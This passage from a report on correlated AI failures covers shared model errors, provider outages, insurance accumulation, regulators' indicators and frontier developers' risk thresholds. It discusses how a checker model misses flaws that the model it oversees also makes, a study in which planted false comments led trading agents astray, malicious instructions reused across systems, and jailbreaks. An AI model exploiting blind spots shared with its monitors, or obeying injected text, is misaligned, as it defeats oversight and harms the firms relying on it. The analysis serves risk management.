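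Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to about 95%, so it achieved 44% of the possible improvement. When all five programs came from one model, it achieved only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the language made little. Some pairs of models were much less alike than others, so a company could gain by choosing a second model that makes different mistakes from the first.

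Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty code and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. Counting shared test failures can therefore underestimate how much two models' faults overlap.

### When one model checks another

Many companies use a second AI model to check the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) shows that the chance of a mistake getting past both is the product of their average error rates plus the covariance between those rates. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both models, so multiplying the average rates alone understates that chance.

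Suppose half of a company's coding tasks are easy and half are hard. The first model introduces a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, an average of 10%. The checker misses 5% of flaws in easy tasks and 35% in hard ones, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 2% of all tasks will have an undetected flaw. The correct figure is the average of 2% × 5% and 18% × 35%, which is 3.2%. A dashboard that multiplied the averages would therefore understate undetected flaws by more than a third.

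Ghanem suggests testing a checker on two sets of flaws, one from the model it supervises and one from elsewhere. In Ghanem's example, the checker would miss 32% of the supervised model's flaws and 20% of the others, a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem reports no results from this test, but Goel and colleagues had measured something similar in 2025. They calculated how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance, and found that more capable models share more mistakes. They argued that this undermines using AI models to oversee other models.

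Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim's team found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers and linked it to shared architectures. If a question has three equally tempting wrong options, two models that are both wrong will pick the same one by chance a third of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so the questions may account for part of the difference between 33% and 60%.

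The highest published correlation between models' errors, an average of 0.77, needs the most caution. It comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro concluded that the three were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions turn out yes, and two models guess at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. The 0.77 therefore shouldn't be used as ρ in the variance formula. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on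 average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, human forecasts later moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if both were approaching the truth. The sample gave only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The human forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

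### Trading agents that read the same false news

Ross and colleagues studied whether more capable models act more alike, and what happens when they trade in the same market. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. A trader should buy a share worth $120 that is selling for $100. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and used a regression to remove the part that responded to this gap. They then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

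The models' remaining behaviour was correlated, more strongly for pairs that scored better on general benchmarks. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The variance of a single model's remaining behaviour was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010. That corresponds to a correlation between models (ρ) of about 0.48, so averaging many models reduces variance no more than averaging about two independent models would.

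Capability itself may not produce shared mistakes. The remaining behaviour includes sensible reactions to analysts' opinions, which good traders should share. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs, and too few pairs shared a provider to rule out a provider effect. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The relationship probably depends on the task and on how researchers measure it.

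In the second part of the study, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. As models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were models, the average gap was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. The models' similarity helped here because they all received accurate information and traded in the right direction.

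Then every model received the same eight comments each round, which claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower estimate. After the value rose to $120, a model that relied on the comments would estimate the share's value at $92 to $96 and sell at $100 when it should have bought. With models as the only traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Between 42% and 68% of the models' trades moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

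This is good evidence that a shared false input can turn a helpful similarity among models into a harmful one, but the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets. Each simulated market used only one kind of model and had no informed investor to buy when the models sold too cheaply. Ross and colleagues ran each condition three times, and they acknowledge that the effect could be stronger or weaker in real markets.

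A company can create the same exposure without trading anything. If all 40 of the example firm's systems look up answers in one internal policy database, a wrong entry can cause errors in all of them, whichever base models they use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", even when one organisation controls them all.

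### What a count of base models leaves out

The example firm's concentration index was 0.10 when calculated by vendor and 0.54 by base model. Both calculations assume that different suppliers fail independently. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives a formula that drops this assumption. The effective concentration is ρ + (1 − ρ)H, where H is the concentration index and ρ is now the correlation between different base models.

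The table applies this to the firm's estimated loss, still assuming that systems on the same base model always fail together. As before, the loss is $40 million times the square root of the concentration.

| Correlation between base models | Loss with the present three models | Loss with ten models in equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $29.4 million | $12.6 million |
| 0.1 | $30.6 million | $17.4 million |
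| 0.48 | $34.9 million | $29.2 million |
| 1 | $40 million | $40 million |

If the correlation is 0.1, moving to ten base models would cut the estimated loss by more than 40%. At 0.48, the value from the trading scenarios, it would cut the loss by only 16%, which might not justify the cost of managing ten models. The firm's index would fall from 0.54 to 0.10 in either case, so a board that watched only the index would think the two results were equally good.

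The firm can't determine which row applies from a published figure, because the correlation differs between tasks. It can estimate the correlation by giving each model the same work. Suppose it runs 1,000 old invoices through two base models, and staff find that one misreads 50 and the other 40. If the errors were independent, both models would misread about 50 × 40/1,000, or two, of the same invoices. If both misread 20 of the same invoices, the correlation is about 0.42, and the second model is a poor backup for the first on invoices.

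The overlap between two models' errors would be useful on a dashboard because it can rise before any loss occurs. However, a test on 1,000 invoices will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000, and the overlap does not measure outages. Ghanem recommends measuring each type of fault separately and repeating the test whenever either model changes. Using different vendors is a poor substitute for the test, because their models may have learned from the same public data, or one may have learned from the other's output.

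### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture, though Raghavan himself helped start the debate in 2021. They consider three objections, mostly using hiring as the example.

The most common objection to a shared algorithm is that anyone it rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. Another firm can hire the runner-up at the first. This is a strong reply for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed, and the number of AI systems that fail on a given day is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit, and give film awards as a case where every judge could choose the same actor.

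They also consider whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that an entire social group will be excluded, and conclude that it depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one is certain to exclude a group completely, while using a mixture may not. That case is the closest to tail risk because one severe fault reaches everybody.

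A second objection is about people's control over their own results, including their ability to trick the system. With one algorithm, a trick that works once works everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants facing many algorithms might still find it worthwhile to trick one of them. That may be a fair reply for an employer. At the example firm, however, an attacker who found a malicious instruction that worked on the largest base model might be able to use it against 28 systems, while a trick that worked on only one system would do much less damage.

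Hedden and Raghavan take the third objection more seriously. Several independent algorithms contain more information than one, and they are more likely to find good candidates whom a single algorithm would repeatedly miss. In their simulations, a mixture of algorithms beat a single algorithm of the same quality. But an algorithm that averaged all the others' estimates chose candidates better still, so they argue that a sufficiently good monoculture can match or beat diversity. They admit that such a monoculture may be impractical to build.

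Averaging reduces shared errors less than independent ones. If ten estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.16. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, that standard deviation is 0.30, and every firm that uses the average makes the same remaining error.

Hedden and Raghavan add that competition limits the harm, because a firm that finds good candidates its rivals have missed will profit. That incentive works for mistakes that happen every year, but a firm that pays for a different model to avoid a rare joint failure will look inefficient in every year without such a failure. Its managers may drop the model before the failure comes.

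Hedden and Raghavan make two points that should change how a board thinks about tail risk. Human decision-makers also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive applicants, so it is fairer to compare an AI system with the people it replaces than with perfect independence. A single algorithm is also easier to inspect and repair than a mixture. Hedden and Raghavan begin with the comparison to a farm that plants one crop and may lose it all, but none of the three objections they assess is that everything might fail at once.

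### What reduces correlation, and what doesn't

Developers can reduce some shared failures during training. Cohen and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by random choices in training from mistakes caused by gaps in the data. Training several models on the same data with different random choices can address the first kind but not the second. If a group makes up one in 1,000 cases, a random dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of its members, and every model trained on that dataset may fail the group. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 cases. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

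A company that buys its models can't change how they were trained, but it can add other kinds of checks. Ghanem recommends conventional software tools and mathematical proofs, which don't learn from examples, so they don't necessarily share a model's blind spots. These checks catch only the faults they were designed to find. For example, a program can check whether an invoice's lines add up to its total, but not whether the company received the goods.

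Kohli tested several remedies in a simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. The agents held 5% of a market of 20 large American companies, and the simulation used share returns from 1990 to 2022. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one with 80% of users | No detectable change |
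| Much more personalised advice | 6% larger |
| Large random variations in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Spreading trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| Varying the settings of agents' automatic risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Capping the agents' total trading when it surges | 35% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Using more providers didn't help because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as one that halved a client's investments after a 15% loss. Many agents applied the same rules to the same prices and sold at the same time. The last three changes combined had no measurable cost for clients, whereas the large random variations cost them more than 2% a year.

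Provider diversity helped when the fault lay with only one provider. Kohli gave all the agents on one model a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that model served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider received the same false information, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% however the agents were divided among providers.

The agents in this simulation followed fixed rules and were not language models. Kohli also took the correlation between providers from Ross and colleagues, so the simulation doesn't independently confirm their results. The distinction between shared opinions and shared reactions is still useful to other companies. The example firm could, for instance, update its systems on different days or avoid switching them all to the same backup at once. These measures seem sensible by analogy, but none of these studies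 tested them.

Kohli then tested possible warning indicators in 240 simulated economies with different settings, using measurements from the first half of each run to forecast the worst falls in the second half. The concentration of model providers had no predictive value. An index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trading on prices explained 56% of the variation in those falls. The index had an advantage because Kohli derived it from the same theory as the simulation, but it also measured what the agents were doing together, which provider concentration does not.

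## Failures at shared AI providers, and how insurers and regulators count them

Between June 2025 and June 2026, four failures at technology providers each disrupted many organisations. Two began with errors in the provider's own systems, one began at a network company that rival AI services shared, and one began with a letter from the American government. Insurers and financial regulators are now trying to measure dependence on shared providers across whole markets, which a single company's register can't do.

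### A fault in one region of Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, customers in its Northern Virginia region could no longer reach DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services also use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the system that keeps the database's network addresses up to date.

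AWS runs several copies of the program that does this, so that the others can continue if one breaks. Each copy takes the latest list of addresses, checks that it is newer than the list in use, and installs it. That night, one copy ran unusually slowly. It checked its list at the start but not again before installing it, by which time the list was badly out of date. Meanwhile, a second copy had installed a newer list and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy replaced the newer list with its old one, which the second copy then deleted. This left the database with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the records by hand. The failure couldn't have happened with only one copy of the program.

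Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and fixed it in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers depended on the database. When the database came back, that software tried to reconnect to so many servers that its attempts expired before they finished, and AWS had no established procedure for restoring it.

The fault also affected customers who had chosen other regions. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region, because a defect made the software everywhere rely on Virginia to look up users. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but then blocked customers for almost three hours. One of its subsystems was returning wrong responses, and the centre's designers had prepared only for that subsystem to stop responding.

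Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimated American companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million. Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it also monitors more than 7,000 online services.

A German company that kept its data in Frankfurt would have correctly recorded Frankfurt in its register. The dependence on Virginia was a defect that AWS's own engineers may not have known about. Look-through can't reveal what the supplier doesn't know, so a company also needs a plan for losing the whole provider, including the regions that are supposed to be separate.

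### Two vendors with one supplier

On 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's cloud servers from the network. According to OpenAI, error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT users and about 25% for companies whose software calls its models directly. The worst period lasted six hours.

A 25% error rate at an AI provider can stop far more than a quarter of a company's work. Suppose an AI agent needs five answers from the model to process an invoice, and each request independently has a 25% chance of failing. The agent will complete only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the invoices. If it tries each request up to three times, it will complete 92% of them, but it will send about 1.3 requests for every answer it needs. When thousands of customers do the same, they add almost a third to the demand on a provider that is already short of capacity.

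The failure also reached companies that had never bought anything from OpenAI. Pingoru's *Prepr incident* (2025) records a major incident the next day at Prepr, a software vendor that uses OpenAI's models for some of its features. Prepr kept its notice open for 19 hours and 51 minutes, until about 17 hours after OpenAI's worst period had ended, though it may have waited before declaring the problem over. Prepr's customers would have had Prepr in their registers, but not OpenAI unless they had asked which suppliers Prepr relied on.

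Tracing each product to its base model would have found that dependence, but not a shared dependence on the network company Cloudflare, which had an outage of about five and a half hours on 18 November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported that the outage affected OpenAI's ChatGPT and apparently also Anthropic's Claude. About 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, which speeds up page loading by keeping copies of sites in data centres around the world. A company whose staff used ChatGPT, with Claude as a backup, could have lost both assistants even though they came from different vendors and ran on different base models. Software that called the models directly may have taken a different route and kept working.

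Suppose each of the two services is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. One shared outage of five and a half hours would equal the joint downtime expected over 25 years.

### A model withdrawn by government order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that the American government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access for foreign nationals. According to Willing's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from the rest, so it disabled the models for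 everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

The government was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get them to expose weaknesses in software. IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised this concern. But the models hadn't malfunctioned for customers, so a company's error rates and drift scores would have been normal that afternoon.

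Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* noted. That probably limited the damage, because few companies can rebuild important systems around a new model in three days. The same order against a model that customers had used for a year would have done them much more harm. Steptoe, another law firm, concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

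A second American model would have been a good backup in June, because the order covered only two models, both Anthropic's, but it would be a poor backup if an order covered every model above some level of ability. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for others to run, could keep using its copy unless the law also forbade that.

| Event | What a vendor register might show | What it leaves out | How a company could look for it |
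|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Prepr | The model behind Prepr's features | Ask the vendor |
| AWS, October 2025 | AWS, Frankfurt region | A link from Frankfurt to Virginia | Rehearse losing all of AWS |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The network company in front of both | Compare the two vendors' own suppliers |
| Government order, June 2026 | Anthropic | The model version each system needs | Record versions and practise switching to an older one |

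### One event, many claims

Insurers call it accumulation when one event can trigger claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies $1 million of cover each against a failure of their AI systems. Each company has a 1% chance of claiming in any year, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. It charges $15,000 a year for each policy, or $15 million in total. If the failures are independent, the insurer will receive more than 18 claims in fewer than one year in 100.

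Now suppose 600 of the companies use the same model, and they would all claim if it failed but for no other reason. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average. But about once in 100 years, it will owe at least $600 million in one year, or 40 years of premiums. The 1,000 application forms would be the same as before unless the insurer had asked about base models.

An insurer that wanted to be sure of paying would have to keep $600 million available. If its investors expected a return of 10% a year on that money, the cost would be $60 million, or $100,000 for each of the 600 policies. Few companies would pay that much for cover with an expected claim of $10,000.

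Ordinary claims give little warning of such a year. Many policies pay nothing for the first hours of an outage, known as the waiting period. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* quotes the analytics firm CyberCube as saying that most waiting periods are between 8 and 12 hours and that the AWS disruption lasted 15 or 16. Suppose a company loses $10,000 an hour and its policy pays for every hour after the twelfth. It would receive $35,000 for a 15.5-hour outage and $190,000, more than five times as much, for one twice as long.

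Most AI outages are much shorter than that. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) describes one that lasted about two hours, and APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) recorded a partial ChatGPT outage of 25 minutes. Neither would have led to a payment under an 8-hour waiting period. An insurer that judged the danger by its claims would see a clean record, just as BP's managers at Texas City saw a falling injury rate. Logging every outage, however short, would provide a better indicator because it would at least show which customers fail together.

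Even after an event, insurers may not know what it cost them. CyberCube estimated that insurers would lose between $38 million and $581 million from the AWS outage, a 15-fold range. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* called the estimate preliminary, but the range is strikingly wide given that the length of the outage was already known. The top of the range is also hard to reconcile with Parametrix's estimate. If both were right, insurers would be paying nearly as much as American companies lost in total, despite waiting periods that excluded at least half of the outage. Losses abroad could explain some of the difference, but an insured loss well below $581 million seems more likely.

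### What insurers cover and exclude

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of AI insurance. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers advertised cover for the threat in 53% of those 461 and excluded it in 20%. In the other 28%, the policy was silent, meaning it neither promised cover nor ruled it out, usually because the insurer hadn't considered AI when writing it.

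These percentages are based on marketing and published wording rather than payments. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and they warn that much less would count as covered under a stricter test based on signed contracts.

Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policy wording. Starting in January 2026, optional wording from Verisk, which supplies standard policy forms to American insurers, lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, and Leung and colleagues judged that it removed coverage for 39 of the 55 threats. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial also made filings. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it.

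Other insurers are selling AI coverage. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Two newer firms, Armilla and AIUC, advertise limits of $25 million and $50 million. None of these products covers losses that accumulate across many insurers' customers when one foundation model fails.

Leung and colleagues consider this the only new insurability problem in their survey. Insurers traditionally want losses to be independent, to have a maximum, and to be cheap enough to cover that customers will pay the premium. Leung and colleagues think the failure of a widely used model meets none of these conditions. They are probably right about independence and price, and the 600 policies above show why. Their claim about a maximum is weaker, because an insurer's loss can't exceed the sum of its policy limits. The insurer could also stop selling policies once, say, 50 customers depended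 on the same model, but it would need to know which model each customer uses, and many customers don't know themselves.

Insurers do cover other disasters that hit many customers at once, such as hurricanes. Leung and colleagues argue that a hurricane is different because it comes from outside and has a measurable strength, whereas a model can fail because of a faulty update, a security hole or a regulator's decision to withdraw it. The version of their paper with this argument is dated 12 June 2026, the day Anthropic disabled Fable 5.

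They compare six possible remedies, which the table lists in the order they expect them to develop.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers promise to pay some claims | Limit customers' legal costs, mainly over copyright | Developers won't accept open-ended liability |
| Customers keep a second model | Reduce the number that fail together | The second model needs real spare capacity |
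| Companies set up their own joint insurer | Let members absorb small losses and buy cover for large ones | Members need similar exposures |
| Insurers share losses in a pool | Spread one developer's failure across the market | It is hard to define who should belong |
| Investors buy catastrophe bonds | Move the largest losses to financial markets | Nobody has agreed what event should trigger payment |
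| The government pays above a threshold | Cover what private money can't | No disaster has yet forced a political decision |

Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, are held back by the same kind of measurement problem as a company's dashboard. A bond that paid out when a model was unavailable for 12 hours would be easy to check, but it would pay nothing if the model stayed online and misread invoices for a month.

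Leung and colleagues expect insurers to introduce lower limits for failures at a shared provider before any of the larger schemes appear. Suppose the insurer with 600 policies on one model kept its usual $1 million limit but paid only $100,000 for claims caused by a failure at a major AI developer. Its largest loss from the shared model would fall from $600 million to $60 million. A customer that had subtracted $1 million of insurance from its reported AI risk would be $900,000 short after such a failure, which would also hit its competitors. UBS made a similar mistake when it subtracted insurance sold by companies that depended on the same mortgages.

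The cover on sale is also a poor guide to what goes wrong. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched the threats they list against 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, and only three for deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent incidents. Drift may cause losses that nobody notices or reports, so its absence from public records is weak evidence that it is harmless. Armilla and AIUC have sold liability cover for less than two policy years, and no AI insurer in the survey has published its claims history.

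### What financial regulators can measure

Unlike an insurer, a regulator can require firms to answer its questions. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of the board's members early that year, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most authorities collected data on how widely firms used AI. Few assessed which AI services were critical, and there was little sign that any had looked closely at how easily firms could replace them. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often, although a new model can spread through an industry in months.

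The board proposed a long list of indicators. The table pairs some of them with a weakness of each.

| Indicator | What it measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI applications from outside suppliers | General dependence | Doesn't show whether the suppliers are the same |
| Critical AI services that rely on one provider or on linked providers | Concentration | Each firm decides what is critical |
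| Reports of incidents at AI providers | Dependence that has already caused trouble | Gives no warning of a first failure |
| Cost and time needed to switch provider | How replaceable a service is | Assumes that other firms aren't switching too |
| Number of firms using each pre-trained model | Possible shared behaviour | Different models can make the same mistakes |

The board also suggests registers of critical AI services and their providers, which regulators would compile from information that firms supply. Such a register could do for a financial system what look-through does for one company, but it would depend on each firm's judgment of which services are critical. Suppose 40 banks use the same model to screen payments for fraud. Each rates the service as non-critical, because its staff could screen payments by hand for the two weeks it would take to install another model, so the register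 doesn't list the service as critical. If the model fails and all 40 banks need the same specialists, who can help ten banks at a time, the last ten will wait eight weeks for a replacement.

Inconsistent definitions also distort regulators' counts. Some banks report a model they bought and adapted as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. If two banks each have ten systems built on the same purchased model and follow different conventions, a regulator will count ten third-party systems and ten internal ones, even though all twenty depend on the supplier.

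Some of the best published figures come from Britain, in surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of AI uses that came from third parties rose from 17% to 33%. The three most common model providers rose from 18% to 44% of all the providers that firms named. This measure counts a small lender's supplier as much as a large bank's, but the direction is clear. Firms rated only 16% of their third-party uses as highly important, or about 5% of all their AI uses. That is reassuring, but the firms rated their own uses, and two years of rapid adoption have passed since then.

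Regulators have made the least progress in measuring correlated behaviour, such as many firms' models selling the same shares at once. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that there is no direct indicator of it, and no stress test of how AI models interact. Firms don't disclose enough about their models, and prices can move together for many reasons unrelated to AI. The board therefore relies on indirect signs, such as how many firms use each model and how much their systems decide without a person.

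Outages may offer a better way to measure this. The board cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. If trading changes when a model goes offline, some traders must have been relying on it, whatever they said in surveys. A company could also compare its own activity during an outage with a normal day. Tools that slow down but aren't in its AI register would be the ones it had missed. The method detects only dependence on a model's availability, so it can't detect traders who all act on the same wrong answer.

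*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) treats single-model and multi-model failures as separate levels of risk. In a single-model failure, many organisations depend on the model that fails, whereas in a multi-model failure, different models fail together because they share data or design. The paper criticises the EU's AI Act for identifying models that pose systemic risk mainly by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. That threshold could exclude a smaller model built into a country's payment systems and include a larger one that few organisations use. The EU's Digital Services Act instead applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User counts are a better starting point for measuring dependence, though one hospital may depend on a model more than a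 million casual users do.

Singapore's October guidelines are the clearest new step by a supervisor in 2026. If they lead firms to record base models in their AI inventories, the Monetary Authority of Singapore could combine the entries into a national register.

### Whether one large provider is safer

A company might reply that it uses a large provider because large providers fail less often. The Financial Stability Board partly agrees, saying that well-resourced suppliers can improve a firm's security and resilience, and that having too many suppliers may make a firm's systems hard to manage.

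Suppose 100 companies each run their own system, and each system has a 3% chance a year of a failure that costs $1 million. If they all moved to one large provider, the chance of a failure would fall to 0.5% a year, but a failure would affect all 100 companies at once.

| | 100 separate systems | One large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's chance of failure | 3% | 0.5% |
| Average total loss per year | $3 million | $0.5 million |
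| 99% VaR of the total | $8 million | $0 |
| Loss if every system fails | $100 million, almost impossible | $100 million, one year in 200 |

Each company is right to move to the provider, which does better in all of the first three rows. The VaR is zero because the disaster happens in fewer than one year in 100. Separate systems would have the lower average loss only if a joint failure cost more than $600 million, six times the sum of the individual losses. That is implausible for 100 restaurants that lose their booking software, but more plausible for 100 banks, because a failure at all of them could stop payments for people and businesses that aren't their customers. Much of that extra loss would fall on others, so the banks have little reason to include it when they choose a provider.

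The AWS outage supports both sides. Few small companies could have found such an obscure fault within an hour, and AWS protected every customer from a repeat by switching off the faulty automation worldwide. But its scale also slowed recovery, since a company with 50 servers would not have overwhelmed itself by reconnecting to them.

Providers can keep much of the advantage of size while reducing the chance of a joint failure. If the imaginary provider installed each update for five customers first and waited for problems to appear, a faulty update would cost $5 million instead of $100 million. This precaution would not have helped users of Fable 5, because Anthropic had to switch the model off for everyone at once.

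## Risk indicators at frontier AI developers

A fault in a widely used model can affect every company that depends on it, so customers, insurers and regulators rely on the developer's controls. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish safety frameworks describing how they will keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe such as a biological attack. In a framework, the developer typically names a dangerous ability, describes the test result that would show a model has it, and promises stronger safeguards for any such model.

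These promises resemble a bank's limits. The test result is a key risk indicator (KRI), and developers call the level that triggers action a capability threshold. A key control indicator (KCI) measures whether a safeguard works. One example is the monthly number of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) took both terms from risk management in older industries. They want a developer to begin by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity. American aviation regulators, for example, accept less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, but ask developers to set and document their own until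 that happens.

In a fictional example, a developer wants to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tests, the developer must meet a specified level of security against theft of the model. Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the Cybench threshold and the security level determines the third.

If a major attack can happen only after criminals steal the model, the developer can calculate the highest chance of theft it can accept. It divides its 1% tolerance for a major attack by the chance of an attack once criminals have the model.

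| Model's hacking score | Yearly chance of a $500 million attack if criminals have the model | Highest acceptable yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 25% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% |

As the score rises, the developer needs better security to stay within the same risk tolerance. It might isolate the computers that store the model, let only approved software run on them, and watch for disloyal employees. If it can't make theft unlikely enough, Campos and colleagues say it must stop development until it can. They also recommend predicting scores before training begins, since strong security takes a long time to build.

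The middle column is the hardest to fill in. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks forms a benchmark whose scores correspond to estimated harm. The developer can then divide an attack into steps, ask the experts about each one, and combine their answers.

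Simulation is useful for that last stage because experts disagree. Suppose criminals make 30 serious attempts a year and each success costs $30 million. If half the experts expect 5% of attempts to succeed and half expect 15%, they forecast annual losses of $45 million and $135 million respectively. The average is $90 million, which no expert predicts. A simulation that repeatedly draws from the experts' answers would preserve the disagreement and show how often losses exceed the tolerance. It couldn't correct a mistake that all the experts share. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to quantify the links between abilities and harm.

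Both kinds of indicator can also fail in use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to measure further improvement. Similarly, the level gauge at Texas City could not show how far the liquid had risen above the gauge's range.

Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Campos and colleagues propose a risk register that lists the risk before and after safeguards, much like gross and net exposure. A developer that assumed its classifiers were complete would have understated its net risk for those eleven months, but its gross figure would still have been correct.

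Developers do sometimes act when a model crosses a risk threshold. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of developing its Astra model in August after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold.

### What developers have committed to

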